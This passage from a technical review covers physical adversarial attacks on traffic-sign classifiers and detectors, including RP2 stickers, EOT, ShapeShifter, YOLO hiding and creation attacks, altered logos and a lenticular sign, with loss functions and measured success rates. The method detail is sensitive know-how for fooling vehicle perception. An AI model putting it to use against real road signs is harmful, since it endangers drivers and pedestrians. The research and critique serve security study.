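EOT and RP2 differ mainly in where their views of the object come from. EOT generates all of them by computation, while RP2 combines photographs of the real object with synthetic changes. Eykholt and colleagues argue that physical effects are complex and synthetic transformations may miss some of them. Athalye and colleagues counter that RP2 needs a large number of photographs, taken and prepared by hand, for every new object. They describe RP2 as relying on a fixed set of such photographs, omitting its synthetic changes. Wiyatno and colleagues also name the effort of collecting photographs as RP2's major limitation. That effort seems manageable for a stop sign, because the design is standard and an attacker needs to collect the photographs only once.

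The two methods also treat colour differently. RP2 steers the pattern towards colours the printer can produce, while EOT allows for colour errors by including them among its transformations. For printed objects, Athalye and colleagues multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and shifted it by up to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1. They found this useful because their colour 3D printer gave different results from one print to the next.

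Athalye et al. tested expectation over transformation (EOT) on Inception v3, using everyday objects rather than signs. For each of 1,000 photographs, they chose a random target class and tested the perturbed image in 1,000 random views, rotated by up to 22.5 degrees either way and scaled by 0.9 to 1.4. On average, the classifier returned the target class in 96.4% of the views. For 200 combinations of a computer-modelled object and a target class, the average was 83.4%, though the rate varied widely between combinations. They then 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each from all sides. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and recognised it as a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and recognised it as a baseball in ten.

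EOT doesn't guarantee that a perturbation will work for views outside the chosen distribution, and a wider distribution generally requires a more visible perturbation. The scales in the photograph test vary by a factor of about 1.6, while a sign grows eightfold in the image as a camera approaches from 40 feet to 5 feet. Cropping and resizing would undo most of that growth but would not restore the detail lost at long range. Neither group ran both methods on the same object, so the experiments don't show whether using real photographs justifies the extra work. Later researchers often chose the easier option of using only synthetic transformations, as Pavlitska and colleagues did in their 2024 attack.

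### Fifteen positions and a moving car

No standard test for physical attacks existed in 2017, so Eykholt and colleagues designed one in two stages. In the stationary test, they photographed the sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, ranging from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and 0 to 60 degrees. In the drive-by test, they mounted a smartphone on a car, started recording about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign and drove straight towards it at up to 20 mph.

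They calculate the attack success rate as

$$\frac{\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{1}\{f_\theta(A(c^{d,g}))=y^*\ \wedge\ f_\theta(c^{d,g})=y\}}{\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{1}\{f_\theta(c^{d,g})=y\}}$$

Here $c^{d,g}$ is a photograph of the clean sign from distance $d$ and angle $g$, $A(c^{d,g})$ is the matching photograph of the altered sign, and $y$ is the true class. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the positions from which the classifier labels the clean sign correctly, and the numerator counts how many of those positions lead it to label the altered sign as the target class. Any other wrong label counts as a failed attack.

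In the test of abstract stickers on GTSRB-CNN, the target for the stop sign was "speed limit 80". The classifier gave that answer at 12 of the 15 positions, "stop" at two and "keep right" at one. It identified the clean sign correctly at all 15, so the formula gives a success rate of 12/15, or 80%. If any wrong answer counted, the rate would be 13/15, or about 87%. The two "stop" answers came at 15 degrees from 10 and 15 feet. At the same angle from 5 and 20 feet, the classifier chose the target class with at least 94% confidence, so an attack can evidently fail at some distances and still work from both closer and farther away.

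| Perturbation | Classifier | Target class | Stationary test | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a whole stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 100% of frames |
| Poster with altered arrow, right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | Not reported |
| Graffiti stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | Not reported |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 84.8% of frames |
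| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 87.5% of frames |

With one photograph at each of the 15 positions, a single failure lowers the success rate by almost seven percentage points. The rate also depends on which positions were chosen. Eight were within 10 feet of the sign, and from 25 feet outwards the camera always faced it squarely. The graffiti stickers, which spelled "LOVE" and "HATE", failed five times, all at those eight close positions. Had Eykholt and colleagues tested only from 15 feet and beyond, this attack, the weakest in the table, would have scored 100%.

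The success rates also don't show how widely confidence varied. LISA-CNN gave the poster's target class an average probability of 81%. The abstract stickers had the same perfect success rate, but the probability of their target class fell as low as 37% at one position, with "stop" at 31%. On the right-turn sign, a high $\lambda$ and a mask covering only the arrow kept the change subtle, and "stop" was the top prediction at one position with just 13%. That still counts as a success, though a system that ignored uncertain answers would probably have discarded it. But LISA-CNN did not recognise the altered right-turn sign from any position.

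For the drive-by test, Eykholt and colleagues classified every tenth frame, reasoning that a car would not have time to process them all. Using every fifteenth frame made no significant difference. They report percentages but not frame counts. At a steady 20 mph, the approach takes about 8.5 seconds, which gives about 25 sampled frames at 30 frames per second. Each percentage may therefore be based on a few dozen frames, from one or two drives along a single straight track.

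They expected a vehicle to take a majority vote over several frames before acting. An attack with an 85% success rate would easily win such a vote if its failures were evenly spread, but they did not build a voting system or report where on the approach the failures occurred. Tests on whole vehicles came later. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reported that attacks which often fooled a detector caused no stop sign violations at common speeds.

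LISA-CNN was still in use in 2025, when *Adversarial Universal Stickers* tested its attack only on that network, on the grounds that it is the most common model for traffic sign recognition.

### Signs cropped by hand

In both stages, a person cropped the sign out of every image before it went to the classifier. Eykholt and colleagues did this so that the altered signs would match the clean images they had given RP2. In a car, software makes the crops, and they will be less regular. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argued that cropping and resizing remove most of the effect of distance and angle. This point became central to the dispute over attacks on detectors.

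Eykholt and colleagues later tested the abstract stickers with pseudo-random crops that contained at least most of the sign. The average targeted success rate fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. When any wrong answer counted as a success, the rates were 90% and 100%. The researchers point out that failing to recognise a stop sign is a safety risk whichever wrong label the classifier gives it. But the 100% on GTSRB-CNN is higher than the 87% from carefully cropped images, and they give no results for unaltered signs under the same random crops, so the poor crops may have caused some of the errors.

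## Attacks on detectors: mislabelled, hidden and invented signs

In October 2017, a few months after the RP2 stickers appeared, Lu and colleagues ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and drive-by videos from the RP2 experiments. Both detected every altered stop sign in the published photographs. In the videos, they detected signs covered by a poster or stickers about as well as unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues gave no frame counts because they considered the result too clear to need a significance test. Both detectors missed more signs, altered or not, as the signs got smaller.

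They concluded that an attack on a sign classifier poses no particular threat, since cars don't receive cropped pictures of signs. They said that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, but did not claim that detectors were immune.

Their experiment did not show why the stickers failed. Eykholt and colleagues had computed them on the classifiers LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, so running YOLO on the results tested both transfer to a different model and the step from classifier to detector. Either could have caused the failure. Separating these causes required computing a pattern on a detector.

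Lu and colleagues gave four reasons to expect that this would be hard. The first was that the RP2 tests used closely cropped images, which removed most of the effects of distance and angle on the stickers. Another was resolution. The classifiers received only 32 by 32 pixels, nearly all showing the sign, so an attacker might need to change only a few, whereas each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels.

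A detector must also draw its own box around the sign, and it rarely places the box exactly. Benchmarks commonly accept a box if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area that the two cover together. A box of the right size can therefore be off by a third of its width and still pass. The pattern would then reach the classifying stage in a slightly different place each time, which might disrupt the attack. Finally, detectors such as YOLO use context from outside the box, such as the road or the pole, which a close crop removes.

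### Three effects and their loss functions

An attacker can make a detector fail in three ways. In a mislabelling attack, the detector finds the sign but gives it the wrong class. In a hiding attack, it misses the sign. In an appearing attack, it reports a sign that does not exist.

For each box, YOLO estimates the probability $P$ that the box contains any object, and a probability for each class. It keeps the box if its score, the product of $P$ and the highest class probability, exceeds a threshold. Suppose $P$ is 0.9, the probability of "stop" is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.25. The score is 0.72, so the detector reports a stop sign. Lowering $P$ to 0.3 reduces the score to 0.24 and hides the sign, even though "stop" is still the most likely class. To mislabel the sign, the attacker has to keep $P$ high and shift the class probability from "stop" to another class.

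*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) defines a loss function for each effect. The table gives the main term of each loss for one box, where $y$ is the true class and $y'$ is the class the attacker wants.

| Effect | Term to minimise |
|---|---|
| Hiding | $\dfrac{1}{1-P}$ |
| Appearing | $\dfrac{1}{P \cdot V_{y'}}$ |
| Mislabelling, any wrong class | $\dfrac{1}{P}+\dfrac{1}{1-V_y}$ |
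| Mislabelling, chosen class | $\dfrac{1}{P}+\dfrac{1}{V_{y'}}+\sum_z \dfrac{1}{1-V_z}$ |

The hiding term is 10 when $P$ is 0.9 and about 1.1 when $P$ is 0.1, so minimising it drives $P$ down. Both mislabelling terms contain $1/P$, so minimising them drives $P$ up. The sum in the last row penalises the classes that the attacker doesn't want. The published formula leaves the true class out of that sum and includes the target, which would work against the attack and is presumably a mistake.

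The program averages these terms over many images and several boxes per image. It also adds a penalty for departing from the original sign, except in the appearing attack, which starts from a blank or random image and so has no original sign.

### The first patterns computed on a detector

Two months after the October paper, three of its four authors published an attack of their own. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, computed a pattern for the whole face of a stop sign by minimising

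$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ \max_{b\in B_i(T)} s(b)$$

Here $T$ is the pattern and $N$ is the number of video frames. The program places the pattern on the sign in each frame $i$ with the right position, slant and brightness. $B_i(T)$ is the set of boxes that Faster R-CNN then labels as stop signs, and $s(b)$ is the score of box $b$. The formula uses the highest score in each frame, though averaging the scores over the boxes worked slightly better. This is a hiding attack with no target class, so any label other than "stop sign" counts as success.

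The researchers filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, took five frames from each and marked the eight corners of every sign by hand. They used twelve videos to compute the pattern, five to decide when to stop computing and five to test the result. The program changed each pixel by the smallest step an image file can store, because larger steps made it stall, and repeated this hundreds or thousands of times.

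Tiny changes were enough to fool Faster R-CNN on a single image. It missed the sign when the changes were spread over the whole image, and classified it as a vase when they were confined to the sign. A pattern that worked across many views had to be large and conspicuous. Faster R-CNN missed the sign in all 25 digitally altered test frames with the first such pattern, and in 24 with the second.

Lu and colleagues write that these digital patterns also fooled YOLO about half the time. Their table supports this only for signs in front of trees, where contrast is low. Against the sky, YOLO still detected the sign in 138 of 156 frames.

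For the physical test, they printed three patterns, stuck each to a real stop sign and filmed the signs from a passing car. They ran Faster R-CNN on the videos and compared each altered sign with an unaltered one nearby.

| Printed pattern | Altered sign detected | Unaltered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 121 of 185 frames (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
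| Third, most extreme | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

The first two patterns made almost no difference. Their low detection rates come largely from the videos filmed against the sky, in which Faster R-CNN often missed the unaltered sign too. The unaltered sign was also smaller, 20 inches across instead of 30, which makes the comparison even less reliable.

Only the third pattern had a clear effect, and mostly in front of trees, where Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames and the unaltered one in 71 of 77. Lu and colleagues concede that poor contrast with the foliage may have helped hide the sign in the sequence they show. The experiment produced a printed sign that a detector usually missed, but the sign was so dark or so heavily altered that a driver might also have trouble with it.

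### ShapeShifter

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) criticised that sign for the same reason and tried to produce one that people could still read. They let the program change only the red part of the stop sign, leaving the white lettering alone. They also chose a target class, so this was a mislabelling attack.

Several of the regions that Faster R-CNN proposes can cover the same sign, and if even one of them yields a confident "stop sign", the attack fails. ShapeShifter therefore averages the loss over all the proposed regions, inside the average over random views that expectation over transformation (EOT) already uses:

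$$\text{minimise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(r_i,\,y')\right]+c\,\|x'-x\|^2$$

For each random view $v$, the program transforms the altered sign $x'$ and pastes it onto a background photograph. Faster R-CNN proposes $m$ regions in the image, and $L(r_i, y')$ measures how far its classification of region $r_i$ is from the target $y'$. The last term penalises the distance between $x'$ and the real sign $x$, weighted by $c$.

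Before Faster R-CNN classifies candidate regions, it discards many that overlap, and this step has no usable gradient. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by running the first stage normally, treating the surviving regions as fixed and computing the gradient through the second stage only. They repeated this for each update to the pattern, so the regions changed as the pattern did.

ShapeShifter attacked a detector trained on COCO, so its targets had to be everyday objects: "person" and "sports ball". It also included an untargeted pattern. The printed signs were photographed indoors from 15 positions, much as Eykholt and colleagues had done for RP2. The detector labelled the "person" sign as a person at 13 positions and the "sports ball" sign as a sports ball at six, often labelling the latter "cake" instead. Fainter versions of the patterns succeeded at only two and four positions, respectively.

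Chen and colleagues put each altered sign beside a real one in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame of all three videos. They counted any detection with at least 30% confidence, rather than the software's default of 50%, which made it harder for the attack to hide a sign.

| Pattern | Frames | Target class | Other object | Nothing | Stop sign |
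|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 | 0 | 214 | 1 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 161 | 0 | 284 | 0 |
| Untargeted | 367 | None chosen | 6 (bird) | 361 | 0 |

This is far stronger evidence than the December experiment, because the detector never missed the real sign on the same drive. But the attack mostly hid the sign instead of changing its label. Even when the attack was designed to produce a particular wrong label, the detector reported nothing in more than half the frames. For a car that needs to stop, it hardly matters whether the sign is hidden or mislabelled. Chen and colleagues doubt that a safety-critical system would use a detector whose classes include sports balls.

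How well the patterns worked depended heavily on the model. Chen and colleagues ran seven other COCO detectors on the indoor photographs. Six detected a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the untargeted sign, and the seventh detected it in 12 of them. The "person" sign worked better against a few models, one of which detected a stop sign in only one photograph.

### Stickers and false stop signs on YOLOv2

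The RP2 team also answered the October paper, with a version of their method for detectors. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, attacked YOLOv2, which divides the scene into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each. To hide a sign, all 1,805 boxes must stay below the threshold for "stop sign". Their loss is the highest stop sign probability in any of them:

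$$J_d(x,y)=\max_{s\in S^2,\ b\in B} P\left(s,b,y,f_\theta(x)\right)$$

Here $s$ runs over the cells and $b$ over the boxes in each cell. Minimising the maximum targets the box currently most likely to detect the sign.

They also replaced RP2's size penalty, which had led to speckled patterns that lost their effect at a distance. The new penalty was total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. An isolated bright pixel raises this sum on every side, while a large patch of even colour adds to it only along its edges, so the program favours smooth areas that a camera can still pick up from far away.

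They tested a poster covering the whole sign and two rectangular stickers, one at the top and one at the bottom. Each video began 30 feet from the sign and ended when the sign left the picture. They then ran Faster R-CNN on videos of the same patterns to see whether the attack transferred. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector reported no stop sign.

| Test | Poster | Stickers |
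|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| YOLOv2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

Eykholt and colleagues don't report how often either detector missed an unaltered sign, so the attack may not account for all of each rate. This matters most for Faster R-CNN. The version they used has a default threshold of 80%, so a stop sign detected with 75% confidence would count as hidden. They set the threshold for YOLOv2 at 10%, well below its default of 25%, so those results are stronger evidence that the attack worked. However, the range was only thirty feet (about nine metres), and a car at town speeds would normally have begun braking by then.

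In the December paper, Lu and colleagues reported that patterns confined to part of the sign only occasionally worked against Faster R-CNN. The 2018 stickers also did poorly outdoors against that detector, so the two sets of results are more consistent than they seem.

The same paper introduced an appearing attack under the name "creation attack". The program places a patch at random in a scene and first adjusts it to raise YOLOv2's confidence that some box there contains an object. Once that confidence passes 20%, the program raises the probability that the object is a stop sign. When that probability reaches 50%, the product of the two values reaches the 10% detection threshold and YOLOv2 reports a sign. With several copies of the printed patch on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLOv2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. All the videos were shot within 10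 feet, and Eykholt and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### Longer range and wider angles

In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tried to extend both hiding and appearing attacks to distances at which a car would have to react. They note that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake on a dry road. Their main target was YOLOv3, again trained on COCO.

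To hide a stop sign, they used stickers covering 20% to 25% of it and minimised

$$\alpha\, C^{box}+\beta\, p(\text{stop})+c\left(\sum |v-v'|^2\right)^{-1}$$

The first two terms are the confidence of the box and the probability of the class, as in other hiding attacks. For the third, the program runs the original and altered signs through YOLOv3 and takes the output of selected middle layers in the area of the sign. It averages each filter's response into one number, giving the lists $v$ and $v'$. The term shrinks as the lists move apart, so minimizing it favours changes that disturb the network's internal description of the sign before the final prediction. Zhao and colleagues credit this term with a 7% gain in distance and angle.

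The appearing attack exploits the way YOLOv3 handles size. YOLOv3 uses three grids, for large, medium and small objects, and reports an object if any grid detects it. The grid for small objects works from few pixels and is the easiest to fool. A whole poster looks small from far away, but only its centre does from close up. Zhao and colleagues therefore nested one pattern inside another. Their training program adjusted the whole poster when it appeared small in an image and only the centre when it appeared large.

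They filmed the hiding stickers on a real stop sign and the appearing pattern as a poster 60 cm wide, outdoors at 5 to 25 metres. Hiding worked better from farther away. Averaged over four angles, it succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. It also worked better from the side, succeeding in 83% of frames at 60 degrees compared with 60% from straight ahead. The appearing attack worked better up close and from straight ahead. On a cloudy day, it succeeded in more than 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres from every angle, and from straight ahead its success rate stayed above 80% at distances up to 25 metres. In sunshine, its success rate fell quickly beyond 15 metres.

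This pattern makes sense, because anything that makes signs harder to detect helps to hide a real sign but also makes a false one less likely to be detected. Zhao and colleagues checked whether wide angles alone explained the hiding rates, and found that YOLOv3 detected the unaltered sign almost as well from the side as from the front. They attribute the effect of distance to the detector's own limits. It recognises a sign better from nearby, so the stickers are less likely to hide it. Hiding was weakest from the front, which is mostly how a driver sees a stop sign when approaching it, but the detector still missed the sign in most frames from that angle.

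### The four reasons after 2017

The drive-by test of ShapeShifter refutes the argument about cropping, because Faster R-CNN received whole frames and the patterns worked as the sign grew from a few pixels to a large part of the picture. But from 5 feet away and at an angle of 60 degrees, the detector still recognised all three of the stronger printed signs as stop signs. Chen and colleagues point out that they had not simulated the distortion caused by such an angle. Zhao and colleagues did simulate it, and their stickers worked at 60 degrees.

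High resolution gave little protection by itself. Lu and colleagues fooled Faster R-CNN on single images with barely visible changes, and more pixels can help an attacker because many tiny changes add up. Shrinking an image to half its size and enlarging it again restored detection in all ten of their single-image cases. The patterns computed over many views survived the same treatment, and Faster R-CNN detected the sign with the first pattern in only 8 of 110 frames. Lu and colleagues suspect that faint perturbations work by accumulating small numerical effects, and that large ones work because the network recognises something in them. One of the ShapeShifter signs fits this idea. Chen and colleagues admit that it looks as if someone had painted a tennis ball or baseball in one corner, and the detector found the ball in that corner.

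Shifting boxes were a real obstacle. In early trials, the YOLOv2 patterns stopped working as soon as the sign moved from its original place in the image. Eykholt and colleagues solved this by placing and rotating the sign at random in every round of the computation. ShapeShifter dealt with the same problem by averaging over proposed regions. Attackers could therefore average over shifting boxes as they did over distance and light, though the shifting probably helps explain why the patterns had to be so strong.

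Zhao and colleagues observed that a detector is more likely to recognise a weakly altered stop sign when it stands outdoors on a pole. To strengthen their attack, they collected street photographs through an image search and pasted the altered sign in plausible places, so that the program had to find patterns that worked even where the sign was easier to detect. An attacker can also alter the surroundings. *NaturalAE* (2020) describes an attack in which a printed board some distance below an unaltered stop sign caused Faster R-CNN to miss it.

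The October paper was right about the evidence available at the time. The RP2 stickers did not fool detectors, and attacking a detector took new loss functions and larger perturbations. The paper also stated that a pattern was more likely to fool a detector only occasionally, from the right viewpoint. Within a year, however, ShapeShifter had hidden a sign from a detector for nearly all of a vehicle's approach.

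### From one stop sign class to fifty sign types

All the detectors discussed so far were trained on COCO. They suit experiments on hiding signs because their weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the test on the same model. But COCO has only one traffic sign class, stop signs, so experiments on these detectors can't show whether an attacker could turn one sign into another. The detectors also have an easier task than a sign recognition system, which has to tell a 40 speed limit sign from a 60, because they only have to separate stop signs from cars, people and household objects.

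Few other researchers attacked sign detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) list 46 physical attacks and classify four as attacks on sign detection. Two are ShapeShifter and the YOLOv2 attack, and a third, *The Translucent Patch*, uses a sticker on the camera lens to hide stop signs from the detector.

Jia and colleagues trained YOLOv5 on TT100K, a collection of Chinese street photographs. They kept the 50 sign types with the most examples and cut the large photographs into pieces of 640 by 640 pixels. The detector reached a mean average precision of 77.8, the best of the six detectors they compared. They then attacked the 40 km/h speed limit sign. They computed one pattern to hide it, one to make YOLOv5 give it any wrong class and one to make YOLOv5 classify it as a 60 km/h limit. They computed a fourth pattern, starting from random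 pixels, to make YOLOv5 detect a 5 km/h limit sign.

The program pasted the altered sign into different street scenes at varying sizes. Besides the usual rotations and changes of light, it added blur to imitate a shaking camera and reduced resolution to imitate distance. YOLOv5 produces 25,200 candidate boxes for each image, most of them unrelated to the sign, so Jia and colleagues selected only boxes that overlapped the sign well. They used the ten most confident of these to hide the sign, since any one of them could reveal it, and just one for the 60 km/h target.

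The researchers made the signs to official specifications for material and size and filmed them outdoors in sunshine, under cloud and at night. In a separate test, they drove towards the signs at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day, from 30 metres away. They also tested four other detectors, trained on the same images, on video filmed from straight ahead. The table shows the success rates.

| Attack | YOLOv5, from a moving car | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
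|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the 40 sign | 96.5% of 824 frames | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Appearing as a 5 sign | 60.5% of 630 | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |
| Any wrong class | 90.5% of 525 | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Reading 40 as 60 | 92.9% of 645 | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |

In the last row, a detector with classes for both speed limits read 40 as 60 in more than nine out of ten frames filmed from a moving car, which no COCO experiment could show. The result covers a single pair of similar-looking signs, and it disappears on two of the other four detectors. Jia and colleagues explain that hiding a sign only requires removing its features, while making it read as a chosen class requires imitating that class, which depends more on the particular network. Another reason they give is that RetinaNet and CenterNet are inaccurate on small signs. This inaccuracy probably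 helps hiding attacks as much as it hurts the others.

The attack's success varied so much with the sign's height, its distance and the light that an average success rate means little without them. Jia and colleagues mounted the signs about 1.5 metres high in most tests and repeated some at 5.5 metres. At 25 to 30 metres, YOLOv5 read 40 as 60 in 3% of frames with the lower sign and 57% with the higher one. Within 10 metres, the share was 45 percentage points lower with the higher sign. At night, the same attack barely worked within 10 metres but worked well somewhat farther away.

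### A test on one car

Jia and colleagues also drove a new 2021-model car past their signs, knowing nothing about the network inside it. They had chosen a 40 km/h sign because the car recognised only speed limits, which it displayed after passing a sign. The car displayed 40 after passing the unaltered sign, but not after passing the sign made to go undetected or the one made to produce any wrong class.

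They counted both as successful attacks. They don't say how many times they drove past each sign or how often the car failed to display an unaltered one, so the test gives no success rate. It also can't distinguish hiding from mislabelling, because a car that misread the sign and then discarded an uncertain answer would also leave the display unchanged. They report no result on the car for the sign that YOLOv5 read as 60, or for the invented 5 km/h limit. A missing speed limit on a dashboard is a much milder failure than a wrong one, and a test on a single car can't show how common even the milder failure is. Other researchers retried three of the published attacks on commercial cars in 2025.

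## Logos, advertisements and blank signs read as traffic signs

Jia and colleagues computed their false 5 km/h sign from random pixels, so it looked like nothing a driver would expect beside a road. The earlier *Rogue Signs* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) started from familiar roadside images, such as company logos and advertisements, and altered a logo until a sign classifier identified it as a chosen traffic sign. The classifier labelled one unaltered logo "bicycles crossing" with 59% confidence, too low for the software to accept. It labelled the altered version "stop" with a confidence of 1.0.

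The attack is possible because the classifier must assign every image, even a logo, to one of its sign classes. Its training images all show signs, so training does little to control its output for other images. Sitawarin and colleagues call attacks that start from logos or blank discs out-of-distribution, because these images are unlike the training data. Attacks that start from a genuine sign are in-distribution.

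*Rogue Signs* argues that misread logos are normally harmless because the classifier's confidence is low and the label changes from frame to frame as the car moves, so the software can discard them. However, a perturbation computed over many views makes the classifier return the same sign, with high confidence, in most frames.

A driver can still recognize an altered stop sign and notice that the car is ignoring it, but may not understand why the car is braking for an altered logo, which doesn't look like a traffic sign to the driver. An attacker who uses a logo doesn't have to tamper with road signs and can choose where to put the logo. The outcome is the same as in an appearing attack on a detector, but the attacker only has to fool the classifier, because a simpler program picks out the round object.

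### From a round object to a printed poster

That program smooths the video frame, marks the edges and searches for circles with a Hough transform. For a given radius, each edge pixel votes for every point at that distance from it. If the edge forms a circle, the votes concentrate at its centre. The method therefore finds a round logo as easily as a speed limit sign.

The cropped circle goes to a multi-scale network in the same family as GTSRB-CNN. The network reached 98.5% accuracy on GTSRB, but the two stages together had a mean average precision of only 77.1% on the road scenes of GTSDB. Pavlitska and colleagues also list LISA and LISA-CNN for *Rogue Signs*, which used neither.

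Sitawarin and colleagues compute the attack from a single picture of the logo or sign, which can be a drawing. A program traces the outline to make a mask that keeps changes off the background, then shrinks the picture and mask to 32 by 32 pixels, the classifier's input size. It computes the perturbation at that size, enlarges it and adds it to the original picture. On a poster 30 inches (76 cm) wide, the enlarged pattern is coarse and has little fine detail to lose at a distance.

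The perturbation $\delta$ is the solution to

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ c\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}F\left(\tau_i(x+M\cdot\delta)\right)+\max\left(\|\delta\|_p,\,L\right)$$

Here $F$ is Carlini and Wagner's loss. The program averages it over $B$ random changes $\tau_i$ in perspective, brightness and size, as in expectation over transformation (EOT). The program is meant to make the target's logit 100 higher than any other.

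The second term limits the size of the perturbation but does not favor shrinking it below a floor, $L$, because printing and filming can erase a very faint pattern. With the $L_1$ norm and $L$ set to 30, the floor is an average change of about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. In practice, this norm concentrates the change in fewer pixels.

The "custom sign" attack starts with a blank disc, removes the limit on the perturbation's size and restricts the perturbation to a shape, such as a heart, a star or the words "Hello, World!". A program then fills the shape with whatever colours make the classifier return the target class.

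### Digital and drive-by results

In the digital tests, Sitawarin and colleagues tried to make the classifier read altered versions of each starting image as several randomly chosen traffic signs. They first tested the altered images without further changes, then applied ten random combinations of changes in perspective, brightness and size to each one. The last column gives the share of these transformed images that the classifier assigned to the target class.

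| Starting image | Attempts | Success without changes | Success with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 logos | 140 | 85.71% | 65.07% |
| 3 blank discs, 6 shapes each | 180 | 29.44% | 18.72% |
| 22 genuine signs | 440 | 54.34% | 36.65% |

Logos were easier to turn into a chosen sign than genuine signs were, probably because a genuine sign strongly activates its own class, which the perturbation has to overcome, while a logo has no such class. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the low rate for discs to the limits on where the program could paint.

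The headline success rates in *Rogue Signs* are higher, at 99.07% without random changes and 95.50% with them. They come from altering 1,000 genuine signs in the GTSRB test set, although the paper's introduction credits them to the logo and custom sign attacks. The test images were already small, so the program did not have to enlarge and shrink the perturbation, and it could also change the background. The same test shows the benefit of EOT. Carlini and Wagner's attack, run without EOT, succeeded on 97.91% of the images without random changes but only 46.74% with them.

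Sitawarin and colleagues used the simulated views to choose two logos and two discs that worked well. They printed these and went straight to a drive-by test, skipping the fixed-position photographs that Eykholt and colleagues had taken of their stickers. They mounted each poster on a pole two metres above the ground and drove towards it from about 25 metres away at 16 km/h, with a camera behind the windscreen. The software processed every fifth frame, or about 34 frames per approach.

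The success rate is the share of frames assigned to the target class, counting only frames in which the circle search detected the poster. The results below are for the classifier used to compute the perturbations and for a second network trained on the same images.

| Poster | *Rogue Signs* | DARTS, same classifier | DARTS, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered logo | 56.60% | 52.50% | 32.73% |
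| Custom sign | 95.24% | 96.51% | 97.71% |
| Altered genuine sign | 95.74% | 92.82% | 96.68% |

*Rogue Signs* claims physical success rates above 95% in its abstract, but the logo attack's rate was far lower. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the logos in the road test had difficult target classes. They also note that the altered genuine signs were speed limits made to read as other speed limits, which may have made the task easier.

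Custom signs did worst in the digital tests but were among the best on the road, probably in large part because of how the examples were selected. The road test used two of the 180 custom signs, chosen because they worked well in simulation. Its results for the second classifier are even more selective, since they cover only the best poster of each kind. In the digital tests, only 3.33% of the custom signs and 14.28% of the logos also fooled that classifier. An attacker can choose the best poster too, so the road results show what a well-chosen poster can do, but not how often the method produces one.

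The project was based at Princeton's INSPIRE group, which has released the code for both papers. Morgulis and colleagues extended the method in 2019 and tested their signs on a real car.

### A sign with two pictures

DARTS also introduces an attack that requires no computation on the classifier. It uses a lenticular print, like a postcard whose picture changes when tilted. The print has a sheet of narrow parallel lenses over two pictures cut into interleaved strips, with one strip from each picture under every lens. Each lens magnifies one strip or the other, depending on the viewing angle. Sitawarin and colleagues proposed a lenticular road sign that shows a harmless picture to the driver and a different sign to the camera, which views it from another height.

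Each strip is half as wide as a lens. The full range of angles over which a lens shows the strips beneath it is

$$O = 2\left(\sin^{-1}\frac{p}{2r}-\sin^{-1}\left(\frac{n}{n_a}\sin\left(\sin^{-1}\frac{p}{2r}-\tan^{-1}\frac{p}{h}\right)\right)\right)$$

Here $p$ is the width of a lens, $r$ its radius of curvature and $h$ the thickness of the sheet below the curved surface. The refractive indices $n$ and $n_a$ describe how strongly the lens and the air bend light. For the driver and the camera to see different pictures, their viewing angles must differ by $O/4$ to $O/2$. Sitawarin and colleagues used a common type of sheet with $O$ of about 50 degrees, so the angles had to differ by 12.5 to 25 degrees.

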